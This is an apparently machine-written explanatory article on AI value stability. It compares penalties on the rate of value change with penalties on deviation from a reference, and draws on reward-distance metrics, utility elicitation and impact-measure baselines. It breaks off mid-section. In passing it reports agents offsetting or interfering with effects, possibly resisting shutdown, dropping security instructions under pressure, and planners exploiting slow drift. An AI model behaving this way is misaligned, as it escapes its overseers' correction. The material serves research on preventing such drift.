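# Keeping an agent's values stable: penalising the rate of change or the deviation from a reference

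## What it means for an agent's values to be stable

Value stability is the extent to which an artificial agent's preferences stay the same, or return to what they were, while the agent learns and acts. A designer can encourage it by adding either of two penalties to the agent's objective. A rate penalty grows with the change in the agent's values since the previous step, and a deviation penalty grows with their distance from a reference set of values. The two can be equivalent over a single step, but over many steps only the deviation penalty pushes an agent that has drifted back toward the reference.

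A hospital's purchasing agent might score suppliers on drug quality and price, with initial weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The hospital retrains it every night on the day's feedback, and because the finance office complains more often than the wards do, each update shifts 0.0005 of weight from quality to price. An engineer compares each new version with the previous one, finds nothing to object to, and approves it. After a thousand nights, the weight on quality has fallen to 0.3. If one supplier scores 9 for quality and 5 for price (a higher score means a lower price), and a rival scores 6 and 9, the agent orders the better drugs until the 458th update, which is the same size as the others but makes it switch to the cheaper ones.

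An agent's *values*, written v_t at step t, are whatever determines which outcomes or actions it prefers. Here they are one number, the weight on quality. In other systems they may be a utility function, a long list of reward weights, or a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Pressure*, written p, is whatever pushes the values at a step, in this case the lopsided feedback. The *reference*, v_ref, is the set of values with which we compare the agent's present values. Often it is the original set, v_0, as 0.8 is here. *Displacement* is the gap between the present values and the reference, x_t = v_t − v_ref, which is −0.5 after the thousandth night. *Drift* is change in the agent's values that nobody chose or approved.

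The engineer approved each of the thousand updates, but she never approved the overall move from 0.8 to 0.3. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) calls this compositional drift, in which updates that are each reasonable where they occur add up to a course of behaviour nobody authorised. Tallam measures drift by comparing each layer of the agent's state (its weights, its memory and its written description of itself) at two times, so drift in this sense is a displacement, with the earlier state as the reference.

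Other writers use the word "drift" slightly differently. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, use it to mean an agent's deviation from its original objective. An agent that strays and then recovers scores zero again. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) compares a simulated persona's values over a whole conversation history with those in its first two conversations. Neuroscientists use the term more narrowly. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) reserves it for changes in neural representations that do not revert and do not affect task performance. Drift in an agent's values, by contrast, may revert, and it matters mainly because it can change the agent's behaviour.

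### Four properties that go by one name

If the engineer reports that the purchasing agent's values are stable, she could mean one of several things. She might mean that each change is small, so that no update moves the values by more than some fixed amount. The agent passed that test a thousand nights in a row. She might mean that the updates shrink towards zero over time. She might mean that the values are *bounded*, so that they never exceed some fixed distance from the reference. Or she might mean that they are *returning*, so that once a disturbance stops, the displacement shrinks to zero.

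Comparing consecutive versions of an agent is enough to tell whether changes in its values are small and whether they die out. Telling whether the values stay within a bounded distance of the reference, and whether they return to it, requires comparing them with the reference itself. Four sequences of displacements from a reference at zero show how much these properties can differ.

| Displacement, step by step | Each change small | Change dies out | Bounded | Goes to zero |
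|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, … | yes | no | no | no |
| 0, 0.01, 0.0141, 0.0173, … | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0, 0.01, 0.019, 0.0271, … | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0.1, 0.09, 0.081, 0.0729, … | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the top row, the displacement grows by 0.01 at every step and reaches 10 after a thousand steps. In the second row, it is 0.01 times the square root of the step number. Its increments shrink towards zero, but it still grows without limit, reaching 1 after ten thousand steps and 10 after a million. In the third row, the values close a tenth of the remaining gap to 0.1 at each step and settle there. The bottom row starts just after a disturbance has pushed the values to 0.1. They then lose a tenth of their displacement at each step and return to the reference.

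The sequence that settles at 0.1 and the sequence that returns to zero have the same step sizes in the same order: 0.01, 0.009, 0.0081 and so on. The first agent is settling into new values and the second is recovering its old ones, so a test that uses only the sizes of changes, however strict, cannot show that an agent is returning to its old values.

The properties in the table do not generally come in a fixed order. Values that flip forever between 0.005 and −0.005 are bounded and change little at each step, but the changes never shrink towards zero. Return can also involve a very large step. If the hospital noticed the problem and restored the original weight overnight, that update would be a thousand times the size of any before it, and by the small-change test that night would be the least stable in the agent's history.

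Even an agent that will return to its reference may stay some distance from it while pressure lasts, so an observer cannot tell whether an agent will return until the pressure lifts. An agent might also return if it is pushed a short distance from its reference but not if it is pushed far.

Ecologists have also had trouble defining "stability". Grimm and Wissel sorted many overlapping definitions into six properties, including resistance (staying unchanged despite a disturbance), resilience (returning afterwards), elasticity (how long the return takes) and the domain of attraction (the displaced states from which return is still possible). Liu, Cichocki and colleagues (2018) start from this list in *Ecological Stability Properties of Microbial Communities Assessed by Flow Cytometry*. They grew microbes in a reactor, altered the temperature or acidity for a few hours, and tracked how far each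 community's make-up moved from the last sample before the disturbance. A complex community resisted the temperature change fairly well, with a resistance of 0.68, but showed no return while they watched. A simpler community changed more when the acidity was altered, with a resistance of 0.50, but then recovered a little, with a resilience of 0.13 (1 would be complete recovery). Of these two, the more resistant community showed less resilience, but no community returned fully before its observation period ended, so the study may have missed slow recoveries.

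### A model with both penalties in it

One formula is enough to hold both kinds of penalty. At each step the agent's new values are the v that makes this sum as small as possible:

−p·v + (λ/2)|v − v_t|² + (β/2)|v − v_ref|²

The values v are a list of numbers, and the pressure p is a list of the same length. The product p·v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the values lie in the direction of the pressure, so the term −p·v is low for those values. With any nonzero pressure, this term alone has no minimum, so minimising it would move the values in that direction without limit.

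The term with λ is the rate penalty, which multiplies the squared distance between the new values and the present ones by a strength, λ. The term with β is the deviation penalty, which has the same form but uses the distance from the reference and the strength β. Neither strength can be negative, and at least one must be above zero. Setting β to zero leaves a pure rate penalty, and setting λ to zero leaves a pure deviation penalty. The factors of one half only simplify the algebra. The squares matter more, because they make the penalty very small for small distances and large for large ones.

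On the first night, the purchasing agent's current values are its reference values, so both penalties measure the same distance and no one could tell from that night's update which was in force. By the thousandth night, the rate penalty applies to a move of 0.0005 and the deviation penalty to a displacement of 0.5. If λ equals β, the deviation penalty is then a million times the rate penalty.

This formula already appears in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* by Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), who study an algorithm they call magnetic mirror descent. Its update for a list of parameters has the same three terms. They call the reference the "magnet". Their regularisation temperature α is β, and the gradient of their loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) is the pressure with its sign reversed. Their step size η enters as λ = 1/η, so a small step size is a strong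 rate penalty. Step size is a routine setting in machine learning, and few people who lower it think of this as protecting an agent's values.

Sokota and colleagues wanted an algorithm for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Reading their parameters as an agent's values is a further step. The version in *NashDreamer* (2026), also for games, works on policies. It replaces both squared distances with KL divergences, which measure how much one probability distribution differs from another, and fixes the magnet at the uniform policy, which gives every action the same chance. This reference keeps the policy spread out and isn't meant to describe good values. The formula doesn't require v_ref to be good, or even to be something the agent ever held.

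The model simplifies by treating the pressure as constant within a step and by assuming that the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers is some guide to how much the values they represent differ. The distance assumption is harmless for a single weight on drug quality, but much less obviously so for the billions of parameters in a language model.

### Why anyone wants stability, and how much of it

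Most work on AI alignment is about how to give a system the right values to begin with. The alignment stability problem is that a system may have the right values and later lose them. An agent that keeps learning after deployment can lose them without deciding to. Feedback may change what the agent cares about, as in the hospital example. The agent's concept of what it cares about may also shift. For example, an agent that protects patients may gradually come to count different people as patients.

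There is a familiar argument that a capable agent would keep its values stable by itself. If it chooses actions for their consequences, it can foresee that a later version with other goals will not pursue its present ones, so it has reason to resist the change. The argument works best for an agent with one coherent goal. It is weaker when several goals compete, because the agent may protect some of them and let the balance between them shift. It is weaker still when the change comes in steps too small to be worth resisting.

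Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* has a good example of the thin slices. Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer, because he is a pacifist and does not want the deaths that would follow. He is then offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent less reluctant to kill. He accepts, reasoning that he will still be very nearly a pacifist and can give the money to charity. He might sensibly plan to stop at five pills. But the man who decides about the sixth is only 95 per cent Gandhi, and he minds losing the next five per cent less than the original did. The hospital's engineer went wrong by comparing each version with its predecessor. Gandhi's case is worse, because his standard of judgement changes along with the values he is judging. Alexander's remedy is to set a fence at 95 per cent in advance. In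 the terms used above, the fence makes Gandhi's values bounded but not returning, since he stays at 95 per cent.

Some writers do not want values to stay where they began. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that values are malleable by nature, that some changes in them are legitimate, and that AI systems should not prevent the legitimate ones. Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who wants as much moral progress as possible to happen before any lock-in of values. Both arguments concern people and societies, but the same worry applies to an agent, because one that always returns to its reference also returns to any mistakes the reference contains. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* puts a substantial probability on general-purpose AI having aims that change over its lifetime. The designer's job would then be to guide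 those aims to a good equilibrium, which may be far from the starting point.

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, distinguishes goal stability from moderated goal evolution, which means change at a measured pace. Someone who wants only a measured pace needs each change to be small but doesn't need the values to return to the reference, so a rate penalty is suitable. Someone who trusts the reference and distrusts the pressure on the values will want them to return, which takes a deviation penalty. Much of the disagreement about how to write the objective is about how far to trust the reference, v_ref.

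### Who applies the penalty

Alexander gives Gandhi two ways to hold himself to five pills. He can swear an oath, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth. A penalty on value change can likewise be part of the agent or imposed from outside.

A trainer can add the penalty to the training objective and choose λ, β and v_ref. The agent has no say in them and need not represent them. The weakness is that the penalty applies only during training. If the agent later meets pressure from its context, such as a long run of messages urging it towards another goal, no new penalty applies to the change in its behaviour.

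Alternatively, the agent can apply the penalty to itself. An agent able to edit its own memory or code would apply it to any edit that altered its values, and could do so without a trainer. The formula is the same, but the agent might now change λ, β and v_ref, which are under the same pressure as its other values. Gandhi's oath has this flaw, because at 95 per cent he already wants to swear a new one with the fence at 90.

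## Choosing how to measure a change of values and what to compare it with

The penalty formula subtracts one set of values from another and squares the result, so whoever applies it, whether a trainer or the agent itself, first has to express the agent's values as numbers. The subtraction makes sense only if v is a list whose entries keep the same meaning from step to step, and v_ref is a list of the same kind. Both conditions were easy to meet for the purchasing agent, because v was a single weight and v_ref was 0.8. For most agents, v could be defined in several ways, and an agent can change a lot under one definition while not changing under another.

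### Utility functions and the rescaling problem

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. If three outcomes have utilities (0, 0.5, 1), multiplying them all by ten gives (0, 5, 10) and changes no choice, because the same option still has the highest expected utility. Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change any choice either. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation.

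The utilities (0, 0.5, 1) and (0, 5, 10) express the same preferences, but the straight-line distance between them is about 10. The utilities (0, 0.9, 1) express different preferences, but are only 0.4 from the original. The difference shows when an agent must choose between the second outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the third outcome with probability 0.7 and otherwise the first. An agent with the original utilities takes the gamble, because 0.7 is more than 0.5, and so does an agent with the rescaled utilities, because 7 is more than 5. An agent with (0, 0.9, 1) turns it down, because 0.7 is less than 0.9. A squared penalty would be more than six hundred times as large for the rescaling as for the change of preferences.

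The usual fix is to normalise the utilities by subtracting the lowest from each, then dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest.

| Utilities | Raw distance from (0, 0.5, 1) | Distance after normalising | Takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0, 5, 10 | 10.06 | 0 | yes |
| 0, 0.9, 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | no |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | no |

Normalising also makes the number for the middle outcome equal to the probability of winning at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the certain outcome. A gap of 0.4 therefore means that the two agents disagree about every gamble of this kind with a probability of winning between 0.5 and 0.9. If the gap is small, they disagree about few such gambles.

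The guarantee depends on which outcomes are in the list. If we add a catastrophe that both agents value at −99, the range becomes 100 and the normalised utilities become (0, 0.99, 0.995, 1) and (0, 0.99, 0.999, 1). The distance shrinks from 0.4 to 0.004, although the agents still disagree about exactly the same gambles. A designer who normalises has to keep the list of outcomes fixed and set the strength of the penalty for that list.

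The scale of the utilities matters when an agent chooses at random, giving each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, as many learning systems do. Such an agent picks the best of the three outcomes 51 per cent of the time with utilities (0, 0.5, 1) and 99 per cent of the time with (0, 5, 10), so normalising would hide a real change in its behaviour. The scale also matters when a reward and a penalty are combined in one sum. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) shows, for the penalty it proposes, that a designer who multiplies the reward by some factor can keep the best policy unchanged by multiplying the penalty's strength by the same factor. If the designer makes the reward ten times larger without adjusting the penalty's strength, the penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the reward.

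### Reward functions and reward models

An agent trained by reinforcement learning receives a reward at each step, so reward functions can differ in more ways that don't matter. For example, a trainer can give the agent a bonus for entering a room and take it back when the agent leaves. This is potential shaping, which never changes which policies are best. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, positive rescaling, and redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected reward.

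A good distance should not depend on such differences. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduces one called EPIC. It converts each reward function to a standard form, which removes the shaping, and then computes the correlation ρ between the two. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), and rescaling a reward function doesn't affect it because ρ stays the same. If we apply the correlation step to the three outcomes above, weighted equally, the distance from the original utilities is 0 for (0, 5, 10), 0.21 for (0, 0.9, 1) and 1 for the reversed (1, 0.5, 0).

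Papers disagree about how much a small EPIC distance guarantees. The natural measure is regret, the reward lost, as judged by one reward function, when the agent optimises another. EPIC comes with a regret bound for optimal policies. *STARC* (2023) objects that, under its own definition of regret, EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst case, and it proposes a family of distances that give both. For a penalty on values, the upper bound means that a small measured change cannot cause a large loss, and the lower bound means that a harmless change does not receive a large penalty. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, adds that any other distance with both bounds must agree with STARC's up to constant factors. Unlike EPIC, STARC distances depend on how the environment responds to actions, so a small distance in the training environment gives no assurance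 about an environment that works differently.

When the reward comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on people's judgements, a designer might use the model's weights as v, since they are easy to subtract. If the model scores an answer by a weighted sum of features, a small change in the weights guarantees a small change in the score, as long as the features are not too large. This simple guarantee does not hold for deep networks, where a small change to the weights in a sensitive direction can change many outputs. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections can also change the weights a lot while leaving every output the same.

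Comparing the scores themselves is safer, but the designer must still decide how close two scores have to be to count as equal. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) tested four reward models on the "Ties" part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark and found them oversensitive, giving different scores to answers that deserved the same one. It used a tolerance of 0.10 on a normalised scale. If a reward model's scores for equally good answers differ by that much, a shift of 0.05 between two versions of the model is poor evidence that its values have changed.

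### Policies and KL divergence

Action probabilities avoid the rescaling problem, since they always add up to one. The standard way to compare two sets of them is the KL divergence. For policies P and Q in a given situation, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)),

where the sum runs over the actions a. Each term takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and weights it by the probability under P.

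Suppose the reference policy orders from each of two suppliers with probability 0.5, and the present policy orders from one of them with probability 0.9. With the present policy as P, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. With the reference as P, it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The two values differ because the divergence averages over the actions of whichever policy is P.

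This asymmetry is larger for rare actions. Suppose the reference policy cancels a standing order without asking once in a million cases, and the present policy does so once in a hundred. The divergence is 0.082 with the present policy first and 0.010 with the reference first. A designer who mainly fears new behaviour should put the present policy first, as KL penalties in language-model training usually do. Putting the reference first penalises the present policy more for abandoning what the reference used to do, and the penalty becomes infinite if the present policy never takes an action that the reference sometimes took.

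For small changes, KL divergence behaves much like the squared distance in the formula. Moving from 0.5 to 0.51 gives a penalty of 0.0002 and moving to 0.52 gives 0.0008, so doubling the change quadruples the penalty.

A small divergence guarantees that the two policies act alike on average over the inputs where the designer compared them. This average can hide a large difference in a rare situation. If the supplier choice above comes up in one situation out of a thousand and the policies agree in the rest, the average divergence is 0.0004.

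Even agents that behave identically can have different values. The purchasing agent's weight on quality fell for 457 nights before its choice of supplier changed, and until then a penalty on its policy for that choice would have been zero. On the night of the switch the penalty would have been infinite, because the KL divergence between two policies that are each certain of a different supplier is infinite. In a market where the better drugs are always cheaper too, the agent would never switch, because an agent with a weight of 0.3 buys exactly what an agent with 0.8 buys. Their purchases can differ only when the better drug costs more. A designer who measures values through behaviour therefore needs to test the agent on choices where its values conflict, including conflicts that rarely arise in its ordinary work.

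### Asking the agent, and looking inside it

No file in a language model lists its utilities. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, estimated them by asking. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs by answering only "A" or "B". They put each question twenty times, ten in each order, because models can favour whichever option comes first. They then fitted a utility model in which every outcome x has a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

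Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

with Φ the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. All pairs of 500 outcomes would come to nearly 125,000 comparisons. Their default sampling rule needs about 9,000.

The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices predicted 92 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting, compared with 50 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. Larger models gave more consistent answers, and the chance of a cycle, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below one per cent in the largest.

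This lets a designer estimate displacement in a model whose values nobody wrote down, but the rescaling problem returns. The formula gives the same probabilities if every mean shifts by the same amount, or if all the means and spreads grow by the same factor, so two fits need the same normalisation before one is subtracted from the other. It would also be wise to elicit the utilities of a single version twice, because a displacement no larger than the gap between those two results may be noise. A small displacement by this measure guarantees similar answers to similar questions, but it doesn't show whether the model acts on its answers.

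It's also unclear how often models would keep their quick answers after reflection. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) call preferences unstable if an agent would change them after examining them, and they report more instability in more capable models. This can be true even though the rate of cycles falls, because a model can give consistent one-letter answers and still revise them when it thinks them over. The evidence for the rise in instability is thin, since the preference experiment covered only GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken.

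One can also look for values in a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations, to predict the fitted utilities. The probes did little better than chance in a model with one billion parameters, but in one with 70 billion they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted from choices. A designer could use the direction found by such a probe as v and watch whether it moves.

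If the direction and the activations along it barely change, the network still carries much the same information about how it ranks outcomes. But later layers may have begun to use that information differently, and the probe would not detect this. Penalising changes in the direction is also likely to penalise harmless changes. The penalty would apply in full to what neuroscientists call representational drift, even though this drift does not harm performance.

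### Choosing the reference

The designer must also choose reference values to measure the change from. The initial values are the obvious choice, since a stored copy settles any later argument about what they were. But a penalty measured from them also applies to every later change that comes from learning. If the hospital finds that a cheap supplier has been selling degraded drugs and deliberately raises the weight on quality from its initial 0.8 to 0.85, the penalty is as large as for a drift of 0.05 towards price.

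Making the approved 0.85 the new reference removes that penalty. But the reference is then only as reliable as the approval, and the hospital's engineer approved every version down to 0.3. Deciding when and how to replace a reference is a separate problem.

A third candidate is what the values would have been without the disturbance. The hospital could train a twin of the agent on the same thousand nights with the excess finance complaints removed. If the twin ended at 0.82, the agent's displacement would be 0.3 − 0.82 = −0.52, and the penalty would not count legitimate learning. This method requires a second training run. It also requires someone to decide which feedback was a disturbance, which is close to deciding what the agent should value.

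The reference can also be a written standard, which people can read, argue about and amend. "Quality counts four times as much as price" translates directly into a weight of 0.8 on quality, but most standards are more like "Put patients first", which could mean 0.8 or 0.95, and need interpreting before anyone can measure an agent's deviation from them. One way to interpret a standard is to write a set of choices with approved answers. Mazeika and colleagues tried something similar when they retrained a model to match its utilities to those of a citizen assembly, whose values the model had never held. They report that political bias fell and that the change carried over to new scenarios.

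### The same choice in work on side effects

Researchers trying to keep agents from disturbing their surroundings had already faced the choice of how to measure a change in the state of the world and what to compare it with. An agent sent across a room with a box may break a vase on the way because nobody mentioned the vase. An impact penalty subtracts β·d from the reward, where d is how far the present state deviates from a baseline state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) treats the baseline and the measure of deviation as separate choices. It tests combinations of the two in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. Performance is scored on a scale where 1 is the best performance and 0 is the unwanted behaviour that each world was built to expose.

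One baseline is the starting state. In a gridworld modelled on a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person while the agent heads for a goal square. If the person eats the sushi, the state differs from the starting state, so agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. These agents scored 0 with both of the more refined measures of deviation described below.

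The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. With this baseline, the agent has no reason to stop the person eating the sushi, because the person would have eaten it anyway. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Several versions of the penalty led the agent to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behaviour called offsetting.

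Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent an agent from undoing its effects to reduce its penalty. It compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is penalised for each effect once, when it happens, and undoing the effect later doesn't cancel the penalty. In their own tests for five possible failures, a planning agent with this baseline passed all five. The same agent failed with two other baselines. With the starting state as the baseline, it stopped a moving pallet that it should have left alone, and with the inaction baseline, it put back a vase it had rescued.

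| Baseline | What the agent pays for | Incentive | Counterpart for values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | any difference from the start, whoever caused it | prevent changes by others | the original values |
| Inaction | lasting effects of all its actions | undo its own effects, even wanted ones | the values without the disturbance |
| Stepwise inaction | effects of its latest action, once | no incentive to undo anything | the previous step's values |

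The last row follows from the definitions. If the world changes only when the agent acts, doing nothing preserves the previous state, so the stepwise penalty applies to change since the previous step and is therefore a penalty on the world's rate of change.

Measuring deviation raised problems similar to rescaling. If the penalty depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, every irreversible act gets the maximum penalty, so breaking one vase is penalised as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability, proposed by Krakovna and colleagues, takes the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, so breaking a hundred vases is penalised more. Attainable utility preservation, proposed by Turner and colleagues, adds up |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)| over a set of auxiliary rewards, where Q_i(s, a) is the most reward of kind i that the agent can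 still expect after taking action a in state s. Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects. Turner (2022) reports in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the method also works in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life. Both measures compare states by what the agent could still do from them, much as a normalised utility compares values by the choices they lead to.

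An agent sometimes ought to offset its effects, although offsetting at first looked like a fault. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline, even with a forecast of later effects, penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the breakage is part of the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. The inaction baseline does give the agent a reason to close the door. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) describes a car that has accelerated and will run over a pedestrian at a red light unless it stops. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent has already been penalised for the collision and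 has no further reason to brake.

On this account, whether the agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect was part of the task. Saving the vase from the belt was the task, while opening the door was only a means to one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it loses reward if it puts the vase back on the belt. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reply that a continuing reward may lead the agent to overlook other harms and resist shutdown, and that many tasks have no moment of completion. They call offsetting "still an unsolved problem" and point out that doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the agent is driving a car on a motorway.

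An agent's values raise the same difficulty. The hospital wants the agent to undo its shift towards price but keep the lesson about degraded drugs. No distance measure can separate these two changes, so the choice of reference must. A twin trained without the finance complaints could still be a poor reference, as inaction can be, if the feedback from the wards was skewed in some other way.

Another penalty equals the increase in deviation since the previous step, so it is negative when the deviation falls. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, note that over a whole run these penalties add up to the final deviation alone. If an agent's deviation goes from 0 to 0.3, back to 0.1 and then to 0, the penalties are 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, which sum to 0 if later rewards aren't discounted. A rate penalty is positive for all three moves, including the two that reduce the deviation.

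Naiff and Goel also think the age of a change matters. Undoing a recent change is often right, as with closing the door. Reversing an old one can do serious harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. After a thousand nights, the hospital's suppliers may have hired staff and signed leases because of what the agent now buys, and an overnight return to 0.8 would harm them too.

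## Penalising the rate of change

A pure rate penalty would never send the purchasing agent back to 0.8, overnight or gradually. Setting β to zero removes the only term in the formula that contains the reference, which leaves

−p·v + (λ/2)|v − v_t|².

The agent's next values are at the lowest point of this expression, where its slope is zero. The first term has slope −p and the second has slope λ(v − v_t), so at the lowest point λ(v − v_t) = p. The update is therefore

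v_{t+1} = v_t + p/λ.

Each step adds p/λ to the displacement, however large the displacement already is. With a strength λ of 9 and a constant pressure p of 1, each step adds 1/9, so the displacement reaches 2.22 after twenty steps. If the pressure then stops, the update becomes v_{t+1} = v_t, and the displacement stays at 2.22 however many more steps follow.

A stronger penalty only delays the drift. If the hospital's engineer made λ ten times as large, the same complaints from the finance office would shift 0.00005 of weight each night instead of 0.0005, so the agent would switch to the cheaper drugs on the 4,572nd night instead of the 458th. The weight on quality would recover only if something pushed it the other way, for example if the wards complained as hard and for as long as the finance office had.

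Feedback rarely pushes in the same direction at every step. If the pressure at each step is instead random and independent of earlier steps, with mean zero and variance σ², the displacement after t steps is the sum of t pushes, each divided by λ. Their variances add, so the displacement has variance tσ²/λ², which grows without limit. With σ = 1 and λ = 9, the standard deviation is 0.50 after 20 steps, 1.11 after 100 and 11.1 after 10,000. The average displacement over many such agents stays at zero because they drift in both directions, but a hospital with one agent can't rely on that average.

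The pushes don't have to be independent or equally large for the uncertainty to persist. *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* (2026) proves that if each further step a language-model agent takes adds randomness but no systematic correction, the variance of the agent's loss cannot fall. The loss is a number that is zero only when the agent's answer is right. This conclusion is weaker, because the variance may still level off.

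Assuming that the changes average zero may also be optimistic. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on three pairs of conflicting values. The agents readily dropped instructions that went against security or privacy, but tended to resist pressure in the opposite direction. If pushes in one direction have more effect than pushes in the other, they don't cancel out, and the displacement grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square root.

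### Useful changes and drift

A rate penalty applies to improvements as well as to drift. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, work this out for a model that is reasoning its way to an answer. They track the probability that the model would be right if it stopped now. Each change Δ in this probability has an expected part b, which is what the reasoning so far would lead one to predict, and a surprise η, which averages zero. The expected squared change is then

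E[Δ²] = E[b²] + E[η²],

so a squared penalty discourages surprises as much as predictable changes, and it discourages predictable improvement as much as predictable decline.

The same algebra holds for an agent's values. The penalty on a shift of a given size is the same whether the shift comes from the finance office's predictable nightly push or from the surprising news that a supplier has been selling degraded drugs.

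Zhou and colleagues propose penalising only the predictable part of the change. A second model learns to forecast the first model's next change, and the first model is then trained to make its changes harder to forecast. Applied to values, this would discourage the steady climb to 2.22. It would do nothing about the random pushes, which can't be forecast and which also carry the values away without limit. Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a synthetic model and left the training of a full reasoning model for future work.

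### Slow change is nearly free

The agent in the formula chooses one step at a time and ignores the steps that follow. Suppose that whoever chooses the steps, whether a trainer or an agent that edits itself, adds up the penalties over a whole plan. To move a distance D in T equal steps, the agent covers D/T at each step, at a cost of (λ/2)(D/T)². The T steps together cost

λD²/(2T).

With λ = 9 and D = 2, the total penalty for the move is 18 in one step, 1.8 over 10 equal steps and 0.018 over 1,000. Equal steps minimise the total penalty for covering a distance in a given number of steps, because squaring means one step of 2 is penalised twice as much as two steps of 1. A planner with a fixed destination and no deadline will therefore move as slowly as it can.

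Raising λ does not stop slow changes from being penalised less than fast ones. A λ of 900 would bring the penalty for the thousand-step move back up to 1.8, but the penalty for the same move in one step would then be 1,800. This is a problem for anyone who wants to correct the agent quickly. Restoring the hospital's weight from 0.3 to 0.8 in one night would incur a thousand times the penalty the agent incurred by drifting from 0.8 to 0.3.

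KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes, so it also penalises a change less when the change is split into small steps. Zhou and colleagues estimate the divergence as about Δ²/(2π(1 − π)) when a probability π moves by a small amount Δ. Moving the probability of ordering from one supplier from 0.5 to 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.37 in a single step, but only about 0.011 in total over forty steps of 0.01.

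A rate penalty may restrain an agent that plans ahead much less than a short-sighted one. Under constant pressure, an early move lowers the term −p·v at every later step, but the planner incurs the rate penalty for that move only once, so it has a reason to move early. In a plan of T steps, moving one unit further at the start gains p at every step, or Tp in total. The best first step is therefore Tp/λ, the next is (T − 1)p/λ, and so on down to p/λ at the end. With λ = 9, p = 1 and T = 20, the first step is 2.22, which is as far as the one-step agent moves in all twenty steps, and the plan ends at a displacement of 23.3.

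This plan assumes the planner knows the future pressure. Researchers in online optimisation study the harder case, in which the learner doesn't know future costs. In each round it picks a point and incurs one cost for its position and another for moving there. *Online Convex Optimization with Continuous Switching Constraint* (2021) traces the problem to data centres, whose operators must match their capacity to demand. *Beyond Online Balanced Descent* (2019), which uses a squared movement cost, points out that this cost links the rounds, so the best move now depends on later costs that are still unknown. An agent that misjudged the future pressure could move too far or not far enough, even by the standard of its own objective.

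### Absolute penalties, caps and budgets

A designer can stop slow change from lowering the total penalty by penalising the distance itself instead of its square. The penalty for each step becomes c|v − v_t|, where c is its strength, and the total depends only on the length of the path. With c = 9, moving a distance of 2 incurs a total penalty of 18, whether the agent does it in one step or a thousand.

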